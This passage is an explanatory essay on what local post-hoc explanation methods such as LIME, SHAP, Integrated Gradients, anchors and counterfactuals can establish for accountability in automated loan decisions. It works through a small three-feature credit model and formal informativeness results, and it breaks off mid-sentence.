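# What local post-hoc explanations can and cannot establish for accountability in machine learning

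## What accountability asks of an automated decision

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a single case. A separate procedure produces it after the model has been built. Banks, employers and public agencies use such models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. When someone asks why they were refused, the answer may be "your debt was the main factor" or "with lower debt you would have got the loan". Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops these methods, have long presented such explanations as a way to hold the users of machine learning to account. Whether they can depends partly on how the methods work and partly on what accountability involves.

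### A learned model and a refused loan

A model here is a rule that turns facts about a person, such as income, existing debts and address, into a score or a decision. Practitioners call these facts features. Instead of a person writing the rule by hand, a learning algorithm adjusts it until its predictions match records of past cases well. For a lender, these records show whether earlier borrowers repaid.

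Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe what happens when a lender uses such a rule. The lender cannot observe whether an applicant will repay. The applicant's features $x$ determine only a probability of repayment, $p(x)$, so the lender picks a threshold $\tau$ and aims to lend whenever $p(x) > \tau$. This means accepting some mistakes, because a few people above the threshold will default and a few below it would have repaid. The lender doesn't know $p(x)$ either, so it applies the model's estimate, $\hat{p}$, to the features on file, $\tilde{x}$, and actually lends when $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$. A refused applicant may therefore be someone who would have repaid even though their true probability was below the threshold. The model may also have estimated that probability wrongly, or the file may list the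 wrong salary.

Suppose a lender uses a much smaller model with three yes-or-no features: steady income, low debt, and residence in postcode P. The model approves every applicant who has a steady income and at least one of the other two features. All eight combinations are equally common, so it approves three applicants in eight.

| Steady income | Low debt | Lives in P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
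| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **refuse** |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | refuse (four combinations) |

The row in bold shows the applicant discussed here, who has a steady income, high debt and an address outside P, and was refused. Under the rule, an address in P fully compensates for high debt, which a lender might prefer not to disclose. The applicant sees only their own three features and the word "refused", not the table.

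The model is opaque to that applicant, meaning that they cannot follow how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) says a model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary, so outsiders may not inspect it. The small loan model can be stated in full in one sentence, so it is opaque only because it is secret. Rudin's main example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether someone will be arrested again, which American courts have used in bail and parole decisions.

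Complexity is the more awkward cause because the lender may understand the model little better than the applicant does. A large learned model may contain millions of interdependent values, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019). *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Nearly half of those firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not credit models specifically, but a firm that only partly understands its own system is badly placed to explain a refusal from what it already knows.

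### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, while a local explanation explains one output for one person. "Nobody gets a loan without a steady income" is a global statement about the small loan model. "With low debt, this applicant would have got the loan" is a local one. It doesn't hold for every applicant, because someone without a steady income would be refused even with low debt.

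Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations with Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers at everyday scales but fails at very large or very small ones. Engineers can rely on it because physicists know roughly where it stops working. The recipient of a local explanation also needs to know where it stops working, but Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that explainable AI researchers had mostly left those limits untested. Someone who mistakes a statement about their own case for a statement about the whole model can end up worse informed than before.

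*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts interpretability methods by two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?" Post-hoc explanations answer the second. They give useful information about an output without necessarily showing how the model produced it, much as people give reasons for what they did although nobody can trace the decision through their brains.

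An interpretable model needs no such supplement, because people can read its decision rule. The strictest test Lipton considers is whether a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the inputs and the model's parameters. No family of models passes automatically. A linear model (a weighted sum of features) with a huge number of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Lending does have a tradition of readable models. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum method, and named interpretability as a reason.

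Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from opaque models that are explained after the fact. Explaining an opaque model usually involves building a second model to imitate it, and the two may disagree. The faithfulness of an explanation is how closely it matches what the original model actually does. Faithfulness is hardly an issue for an interpretable model, since people can read the rule it uses to make decisions.

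### Accountability as a relation

The word "accountability" once meant something close to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landowners to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. In the modern sense, those in power owe the account. Most writers on algorithms borrow their definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

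Under that definition, a press release is not accountability, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody can question whoever issued it. The definition also excludes a voluntary briefing to a regulator that has no power over what happens next. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if they are never imposed, and counts informal ones such as public disgrace. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still get redress if parliament supports them.

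On this view, transparency is an input to accountability, because a forum needs information about how a system works or how an organisation behaves before it can judge either. But if the lender published its whole rule on its website, the applicant would learn that a postcode can cancel out a debt, and the refusal would still stand unless somebody had the standing to demand a reason for the postcode and the power to act on a bad one.

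Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, which differ from a private lender using a learned model. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adapt his definition by dividing it into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the case of the refused loan, the lender might be accountable to the applicant and to a regulator or a court for a refusal on mistaken or improper grounds, with a duty to explain the decision and correct it if it was wrong. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party beside actor and forum, because people harmed by algorithms need a way to have that harm recognised, often through the courts. *Accountability Capture* (2025), a study of record-keeping, still starts from Bovens and infers that any record can support accountability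 if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

It can be hard to identify who should answer for an automated decision, because many people contribute to it. One team chose the features, a contractor may have trained the model, a manager set the threshold, and a clerk issued the decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues argue that learned models make it worse and also make it easier to blame the computer, as if it were a moral agent. Courts and regulators often avoid this difficulty by holding the whole organisation accountable, whichever employee was at fault. The lender then answers for its model even if none of its staff can say how the postcode became an input.

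An explanation can tell someone the reason for a decision, but it doesn't remove the other obstacles to challenging it. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) imagines a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows the reasons but still can't check whether the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether a change would have altered the outcome, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart calls this explanation without evidence, and adds that there may be no forum to hear a challenge, that the forum may have no clear standards, and that a successful challenge may not lead to a correction.

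### Who asks, and what for

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone who calls a system interpretable should say to whom, because people in different roles want to know different things. The main people asking about the loan model are listed below.

| Who asks | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Decision subject (the applicant) | Why the lender refused, whether the refusal was right, and what would change it |
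| Human overseer (a loan officer) | Whether to follow the model's output in this case or override it |
| Auditor or regulator | Whether the model is reliable, fair and lawful across all applicants |
| Court | Whether the decision or the system broke a legal standard, and what evidence proves it |
| Developer | Where the model goes wrong and how to repair it |

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches local methods to overseers and decision subjects, who care about the case in hand, and global methods to developers and auditors. That seems right as a first approximation, but it can leave an applicant without important information. The most questionable part of the small loan model is its use of the postcode. An auditor with all eight combinations would spot this at once, but a local explanation of one refusal might never mention it. The people who want explanations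 also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it, which gives the lender a reason to explain less.

Decision subjects themselves may want quite different things from an explanation. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes:

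- Justification is the case for using the model at all, on everyone it will judge, including whether a postcode belongs in it.
- Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision next time, as when the applicant pays down the debt and reapplies.
- Contestation means demanding that the lender revoke a past decision because it was wrong.

A person who seeks recourse accepts a loan refusal as valid and asks what to change, and the lender has little reason to withhold the answer. A person who contests the refusal suspects an error, and the lender may lose money or reputation if an explanation exposes it. Huang and Grote therefore call the setting of recourse cooperative and that of contestation adversarial. The explanation "Your debt was too high" helps an applicant who seeks recourse, but one who contests the decision has to wonder why the lender chose that explanation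 and not one about the postcode.

### Why local post-hoc explanations became the usual answer

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes local post-hoc algorithms as currently the most prominent way of getting an explanation. Their appeal is that, as a family, they apply to any model, and many need no access to its internals. These methods feed the model altered versions of a case and record how the output changes. (Methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes in the features, generally do need access.) A lender can therefore give each applicant an individual explanation while keeping its rule secret, and can continue to do so after replacing the model.

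Post-hoc explanations also let a lender keep the most accurate model when that model is opaque. This is an advantage only if a readable model would make worse predictions and lead to more bad loans. Rudin argues that it often would not, because simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. Income, debts and payment history are data of this kind.

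## How the main local explanation methods work

The best-known local methods are LIME, SHAP, gradients, anchors and counterfactual explanations. LIME, SHAP and gradients are feature attributions, which score each feature's share in the output. An anchor is a rule that is enough to guarantee the decision, and a counterfactual is a change that would have reversed it. To apply these methods to the refused loan, we write $f(x)$ for the model's output, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and code each feature as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The applicant has a steady income, high debt and an address outside P, so $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and $f(x) = 0$.

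Each method compares the applicant with other applicants, most of them invented, and someone has to choose which ones. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method relies on assumptions. The numbers a method produces are meaningful only relative to the choices behind them.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the model near one case with a weighted sum that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it with this procedure:

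1. Describe the case in terms people understand, such as the words in a text or the three features on the loan form.
2. Generate many altered versions of the case by changing some of these at random.
3. Run the model on every altered version and record the output.
4. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the recorded outputs, so that the closest versions count most.

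In symbols, the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $g$ is a candidate weighted sum, $z$ is an altered case and $z'$ is its readable description. $D$ measures distance, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. The coefficients of the selected $g$ are the explanation.

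With a very small $\sigma$, only four applicants matter: the original and the three who differ from the original in one feature. The model refuses the original and would still refuse without the steady income. It would approve if the debt were low or the address were in P; either change alone is enough. The only weighted sum (with a constant term) that fits all four has a coefficient of 0 for steady income and 1 each for low debt and postcode P. The lender may therefore state: "Among applications almost identical to this one, low debt or an address in P would each raise the output by 1, and losing the steady income would not change it."

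The zero weight on income is easy to misread because it holds only near this applicant, who is refused with or without a steady income. Income matters elsewhere, since the lender refuses everyone who lacks a steady income. The weighted sum is also wrong two steps away. For someone with a steady income, low debt and an address in P, it gives 2, while the model outputs 1.

Whoever runs LIME chooses how to generate the altered cases, how to measure distance, how many features to allow and how wide to make the neighbourhood. Widening the neighbourhood can change the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the sum matches the model's outputs on the altered cases and showing users the result.

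### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its average output over all applicants, and divides that difference among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes the rule for dividing it from game theory, where Shapley values split a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

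SHAP starts from the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant, which is the average output, 3/8 for the small loan model. Revealing the applicant's features one at a time changes the expected output until it reaches the actual output, 0. Each feature gets credit for the change it causes. Because that change depends on which features were already revealed, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

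Let $v(S)$ be the expected output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among all applicants. With $d$ features, the value for feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is simply the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

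For the refused applicant, $v$ takes these values:

- With nothing revealed, it is 3/8.
- With only the steady income revealed, it is 3/4, because the model approves three of the four combinations that include one.
- With only the high debt revealed, or only the address outside P, it is 1/4.
- With the steady income and one of the other two revealed, it is 1/2.
- With the high debt and the address both revealed, it is 0, whatever the income.

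Three features can appear in six orders, and each row below adds up to −3/8.

| Order of revealing | Steady income | High debt | Outside P |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | +3/8 | −2/8 | −4/8 |
| income, postcode, debt | +3/8 | −4/8 | −2/8 |
| debt, income, postcode | +2/8 | −1/8 | −4/8 |
| debt, postcode, income | 0 | −1/8 | −2/8 |
| postcode, income, debt | +2/8 | −4/8 | −1/8 |
| postcode, debt, income | 0 | −2/8 | −1/8 |
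| **Average** | **+5/24** | **−7/24** | **−7/24** |

The literal reading is that, compared with an average output of 3/8 and averaged over all orders, this applicant's high debt and address each lowered the expected output by 7/24, and the steady income raised it by 5/24. Low debt would have raised the output from 0 to 1, not by 7/24.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: they add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem is a good reason to prefer this way of dividing the gap. But it assumes a definition of an absent feature, and most of the discretion is in choosing that definition.

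One such choice is the comparison group. Suppose the lender keeps the model and the applicant the same but averages only over applicants with a steady income. The starting point then rises to 3/4, steady income gets 0, and high debt and the address get −3/8 each.

SHAP requires another choice when features are correlated. In the loan example, the eight combinations are equally common, so knowing someone's debt doesn't help predict their postcode. Real features are rarely so independent. Suppose another lender's model uses only debt and approves applicants when it is low. Half the applicants have low debt and live in P, and the other half have high debt and live elsewhere. The choice is how much of a refusal SHAP should attribute to the applicant's postcode, which the model ignores but which perfectly predicts debt.

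- The marginal version (also called interventional) fills in the missing features without regard to the known ones. High debt gets −1/2 and the address gets 0, which is right in the sense that the model ignores addresses. To get there, though, the method runs the model on applicants who don't exist, such as people in P with high debt.
- The conditional version fills in the missing features from real applicants who share the known ones. An address outside P now implies high debt, so the two features get −1/4 each, and the postcode takes half the blame in a model that never uses it.

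According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using the conditional version, then offered independence as an assumption that simplifies the computation. A lender that reports "SHAP values" without naming the version omits information the applicant would need.

### Gradients

A gradient is the list of rates at which the output responds to a tiny increase in each feature:

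$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

Software for neural networks already computes such rates during training, so anyone with access to the model can produce this explanation with almost no extra work. The method needs features that can change by tiny amounts, so it can't be used on the yes-or-no loan model.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature function that can stand in for a different lender's score. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, where $x$ is income in some convenient unit. The score rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat above that. For an applicant with $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, even though income is the only feature the model uses and the applicant would score 0 with no income. The gradient supports only the claim that a tiny change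 in this applicant's income would not move the score.

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, a reference case to compare with, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case. The method averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled in each feature:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

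In the income example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so income gets an attribution of 1/2 × 2 = 1. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Here they support the claim that income accounts for a change of 1 in the score along the straight line from the baseline to this case.

With a baseline of 1, the attribution would have been 0. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. Loan applications have no obvious equivalent. An application with zeros in every field describes a person with no income and no debt, and having no debt is itself information about the applicant.

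The straight path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the case is also a choice. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two features, and the case has values 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first feature all the credit, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer here seems "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that only their method met a short list of requirements, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with new sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients meets, but this justifies the method only to users who accept the requirements.

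### Anchors

Someone who reads a LIME explanation can't tell which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, the same team that developed LIME, responded with explanations in the form of if-then rules. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same decision, whatever the other features are. Two quantities describe a rule $A$:

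$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr)$$

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the rules that pass, the method selects the one with the greatest coverage.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, estimating precision from sampled cases that satisfy the rule. In the loan example, the empty rule has a precision of 5/8, because the model refuses five of the eight combinations. Adding "steady income" lowers it to 1/4. Adding either "high debt" or "outside P" instead raises it to 3/4, which is still too low. "High debt and outside P" has a precision of 1. Two of the eight combinations satisfy it, so its coverage is 1/4. The lender can then state that everyone with high debt and an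 address outside P gets a refusal, whatever their income.

Here the explanation would tell the applicant that the postcode matters, but it would do so only because of the threshold chosen. At $\tau = 0.7$, "high debt" alone would pass, with a coverage of 1/2, and the method would prefer it to the longer rule. The sampling distribution can also leave the postcode out of the explanation. If at most one in twenty high-debt applicants had both a steady income and an address in P, "high debt" alone would pass even at 0.95.

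The anchors method also requires a decision about how to divide continuous features into bands before it can form rules. For example, one anchor that Ribeiro and colleagues found for a model of Lending Club loans was a FICO credit score of 649 or lower, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. The Alan Turing Institute warns that dividing features this way can create arbitrary thresholds. For a case close to the model's decision boundary, the anchor may also have to list nearly every feature, and it then applies to hardly anyone else.

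Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's output. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict the output on new cases or answer "I don't know". On a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, students who had seen one anchor were right in every prediction they made, while those who had seen one LIME explanation were right in 68.3% of theirs. The anchor group made predictions for only 43.1% of cases, compared with 89.2% for the LIME group, so the clearest benefit of a rule seems to be that people know when it doesn't apply. After a second explanation, the LIME group was slightly more accurate on this model (89.9% to 87.4%). On a model of reoffending, the two groups were about equally accurate after one explanation, but the anchor group was well ahead after two (95.8% to 72.9%).

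### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have been offered it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can follow this explanation without knowing how the model works internally.

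To find a counterfactual, keep the model fixed, choose the output $y'$ that the applicant wanted, and look for the nearest case $x'$ that gets it:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the desired output $y'$, and the second penalises distance from the real applicant. In practice, the search solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

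The refused applicant has two counterfactuals that each change a single feature. The lender can truthfully say, "If the file had shown low debt and all else had stayed the same, the model would have approved," or say the same about an address in P. If distance is the number of changed features, the two are equally near, and the method gives no rule for choosing which one to tell the applicant. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals. They also point out that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

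With continuous features, results depend heavily on the distance measure $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two valid codes, the nearest counterfactual was an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an extreme change in grade average added little to the distance. When the team divided each feature by its spread, the nearest counterfactual became a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. They suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute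 deviation (a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect). This tends to alter only a few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

In the same experiment, the counterfactuals computed with ordinary distance always changed Black students' race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race.

### The output, the model and the world

Readers of an explanation often slide between three claims that need different evidence. In the loan example they are:

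- *About the output:* with low debt, this applicant would have got the loan.
- *About the model:* for anyone with a steady income, an address in P fully makes up for high debt.
- *About the world:* people with high debt are less likely to repay.

A correct counterfactual proves the claim about the output. The claim about the model is also true, but it covers other applicants, and neither counterfactual alone would establish it. No explanation of the model can prove the claim about the world. The model may have learned from too few borrowers, or from records that misrepresent who repaid, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would then describe a model that is wrong about borrowers. Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual to a statement about what someone believes. If someone trusts you because you are a Capricorn, it is true that they would not trust you otherwise, but this is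 not evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy.

In *Commentary on explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) show how much explanations can depend on the model rather than the facts. They trained four kinds of model on the same data from 1,500 people to identify who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in importance for one of them and last for two others. In LIME explanations for the same individual, alcohol consumption counted towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Alcohol can't have had both effects on one person, but each explanation may still describe its own model accurately.

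Business researchers often treat SHAP and LIME explanations as evidence of how features relate to real outcomes, for example what makes customers leave, when the methods describe only what the model predicts. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP (94% of the papers) or LIME (13%). They found this misuse in 42.5% of the papers. In the 56 papers from leading journals the rate was 16.1%, so stricter reviewing may help, but it has not removed the problem.

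Wang and colleagues tested how often such inferences are right by simulating data in which they had set the true relationships. They checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the order of importance. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, and a researcher with real data usually can't tell whether theirs is one of these. Of the data's properties, correlation between features contributed most to the errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them.

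"If the file had shown an address in P" describes a change to one field with the others held fixed, but actually moving to P may change the others too. An applicant who moves there and loses a steady job in the process may be refused again, even though the explanation was correct. Sarpong and Commey make a similar point about attributions, which show causal effects only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose.

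### Finding faults in one's own model

Local explanations have a better record when the model's developer is the one reading them. A developer who finds an attribution suspicious can look at the data, change the feature, retrain the model and find out whether the suspicion was right.

A typical fault is leakage, where the training data contain a clue to the answer that won't be there in real use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model can use this correlation to score well in every test on the same data. The ID would appear near the top of a list of the features behind a few predictions, and any doctor would know that a diagnosis shouldn't depend on it.

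Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar fault in a well-known collection of newsgroup messages. A classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right 94% of the time on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57.3% on a fresh set of religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites. Someone comparing only held-out accuracy would have chosen the model that did worse on the websites, but most people recruited online, without machine learning expertise, chose the better one after seeing explanations from both.

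In another experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Before the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor in its predictions. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small, and the same students answered the same questions twice, so part of the change may come from seeing the predictions a second time. But the explanations highlighted the snow directly, and a second viewing alone is unlikely to account for the rise from 12 to 25.

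Explanations can also expose faults in a model's design. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts molecular activity, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Because an atom's neighbours ought to matter, they inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell those atoms apart.

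In these cases the developer only needed the explanation to suggest where to check. A misleading one would have wasted some of the developer's time. Günther and colleagues likewise think the weaknesses of local explanations may matter little in debugging and much more in legal settings, where people expect to rely on what they are told. The refused applicant can't retrain the lender's model or inspect its data, and the lender picks the baseline, the neighbourhood and the counterfactual.

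## What a local explanation reveals about the model

The refused applicant now has three SHAP values: +5/24 for the steady income, −7/24 for the high debt and −7/24 for the address outside P. The applicant will want to draw conclusions beyond this one refusal, for example that someone with the same file but low debt would get the loan. Even if the lender computed the values correctly and had no wish to mislead, whether they support that conclusion depends on what else the applicant knows about the model.

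### Ruling out models

In a framework first posted in 2025 and revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues treat an explanation as evidence that rules models out. The recipient starts with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of all the models that seem possible. Learning the output for their own case, they discard every model that would have given a different output. Learning the explanation, they also discard every model that would have led to a different explanation. If $f$ is the real model, $x$ the applicant and $\mathcal{E}$ the explanation method, these two steps leave the sets

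$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x) = \mathcal{E}(f,x)\}$$

To compare the sets, draw a random sample $Z$ of other cases and write down every list of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if the second set sometimes allows fewer lists than the first:

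$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_Z \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_Z\bigr) > 0$$

Here $|_Z$ stands for the lists of outputs on the sample. An explanation is uninformative if it rules out none of the lists that were possible before it.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test. "The model refused you because its output was 0" is true of the model but rules out nothing. Excluding a few models isn't enough either. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, so its output changes only in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an applicant's values therefore excludes only the trees with a step exactly there, and no random sample of other applicants would show the difference.

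How many models an explanation rules out depends on which models were possible beforehand. Suppose the applicant knows that the loan model uses three yes-or-no features, that all eight combinations are equally common, and that the output is always 0 or 1. There are 256 such models, and 128 of them refuse this applicant. Among those 128, the highest possible SHAP value for steady income is 5/24, and only the lender's model produces it. By checking all 128, the applicant could work out the whole rule from that one number, including the fact that an address in P makes up for high debt.

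### A twin of the loan model

Now suppose the applicant knows that the lender approves scores of 0.5 or higher, but not that the model's score is always 0 or 1. The same SHAP values then fit many models. The table shows one such model beside the original.

| Steady income | Low debt | Lives in P | Original model | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **0, refuse** | **0, refuse** |
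| yes | yes | no | 1, approve | 0.4, refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 1, approve | 0.4, refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 1, approve | 2.2, approve |
| no | no | no | 0, refuse | 0, refuse |
| no | yes | no | 0, refuse | −0.6, refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0, refuse | −0.6, refuse |
| no | yes | yes | 0, refuse | 1.2, approve |

SHAP averages the model's output over groups of applicants. In both models the average over all applicants is 3/8, and the average over those with a steady income is 3/4. Four other averages are each 0.3 lower in the twin. For applicants with high debt the average falls from 0.25 to −0.05, and for those with high debt and a steady income it falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The same happens with "outside P" in place of "high debt". Each feature's SHAP value adds some of these four averages and subtracts others with the same total weight, so the changes cancel. The applicant's SHAP values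 are therefore +5/24, −7/24 and −7/24 in both models.

The twin decides three of the other seven cases differently. If an applicant took −7/24 as a reason to pay off the debt and reapply, the original model would approve the loan, but the twin would give a score of 0.4 and refuse it again. The twin approves exactly the people who have low debt and live in P. The original refuses everyone without a steady income, while in the twin a steady income raises some scores but never changes a decision.

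The SHAP values are still informative about this model in the formal sense. For example, they fix the average score at 3/8, which excludes many combinations of the other seven scores. But they don't determine whether lower debt would help. Günther and colleagues accept this limitation, and regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

### When the features are amounts

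The applicant is worse off with a real credit file, which lists incomes and debts as amounts. In the small loan model, a counterfactual about low debt establishes the decision for one combination in eight. If debt is an amount, a counterfactual establishes the decision for only one exact set of values, which a random applicant has practically no chance of sharing.

For features of this kind, Günther and colleagues prove that the common explanation methods are uninformative if the model may be arbitrarily complex. Each method becomes informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. Two of them also become informative if the recipient has a stronger guarantee about the explanation itself.

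| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its gradient | limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes |
| SHAP, marginal version | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth, or that the precision is exactly 1 |
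| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function | a limit on the tree's depth, or that no closer case gets a different decision |

The proof for gradients works by building a second model that no sample can tell apart from the first:

1. Take any model $g$ that gives the applicant the same output as the real model $f$. Its gradient at the applicant may be completely different.
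2. Draw any finite number of other cases. With probability 1 none of them coincides with the applicant, so some small ball around the applicant contains none of them.
3. Inside a ball of half that radius, replace $g$ with $f$. Outside the larger ball, keep $g$, and join the two smoothly in between.

The patched model matches the output and gradient of $f$ at the applicant, and the outputs of $g$ on every sampled case. Seeing the gradient therefore doesn't let the applicant rule out any list of outputs for the sampled cases that was possible before.

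A limit on the steepness of the model doesn't block this construction. Günther and colleagues then use a patch in the form of a tiny ripple:

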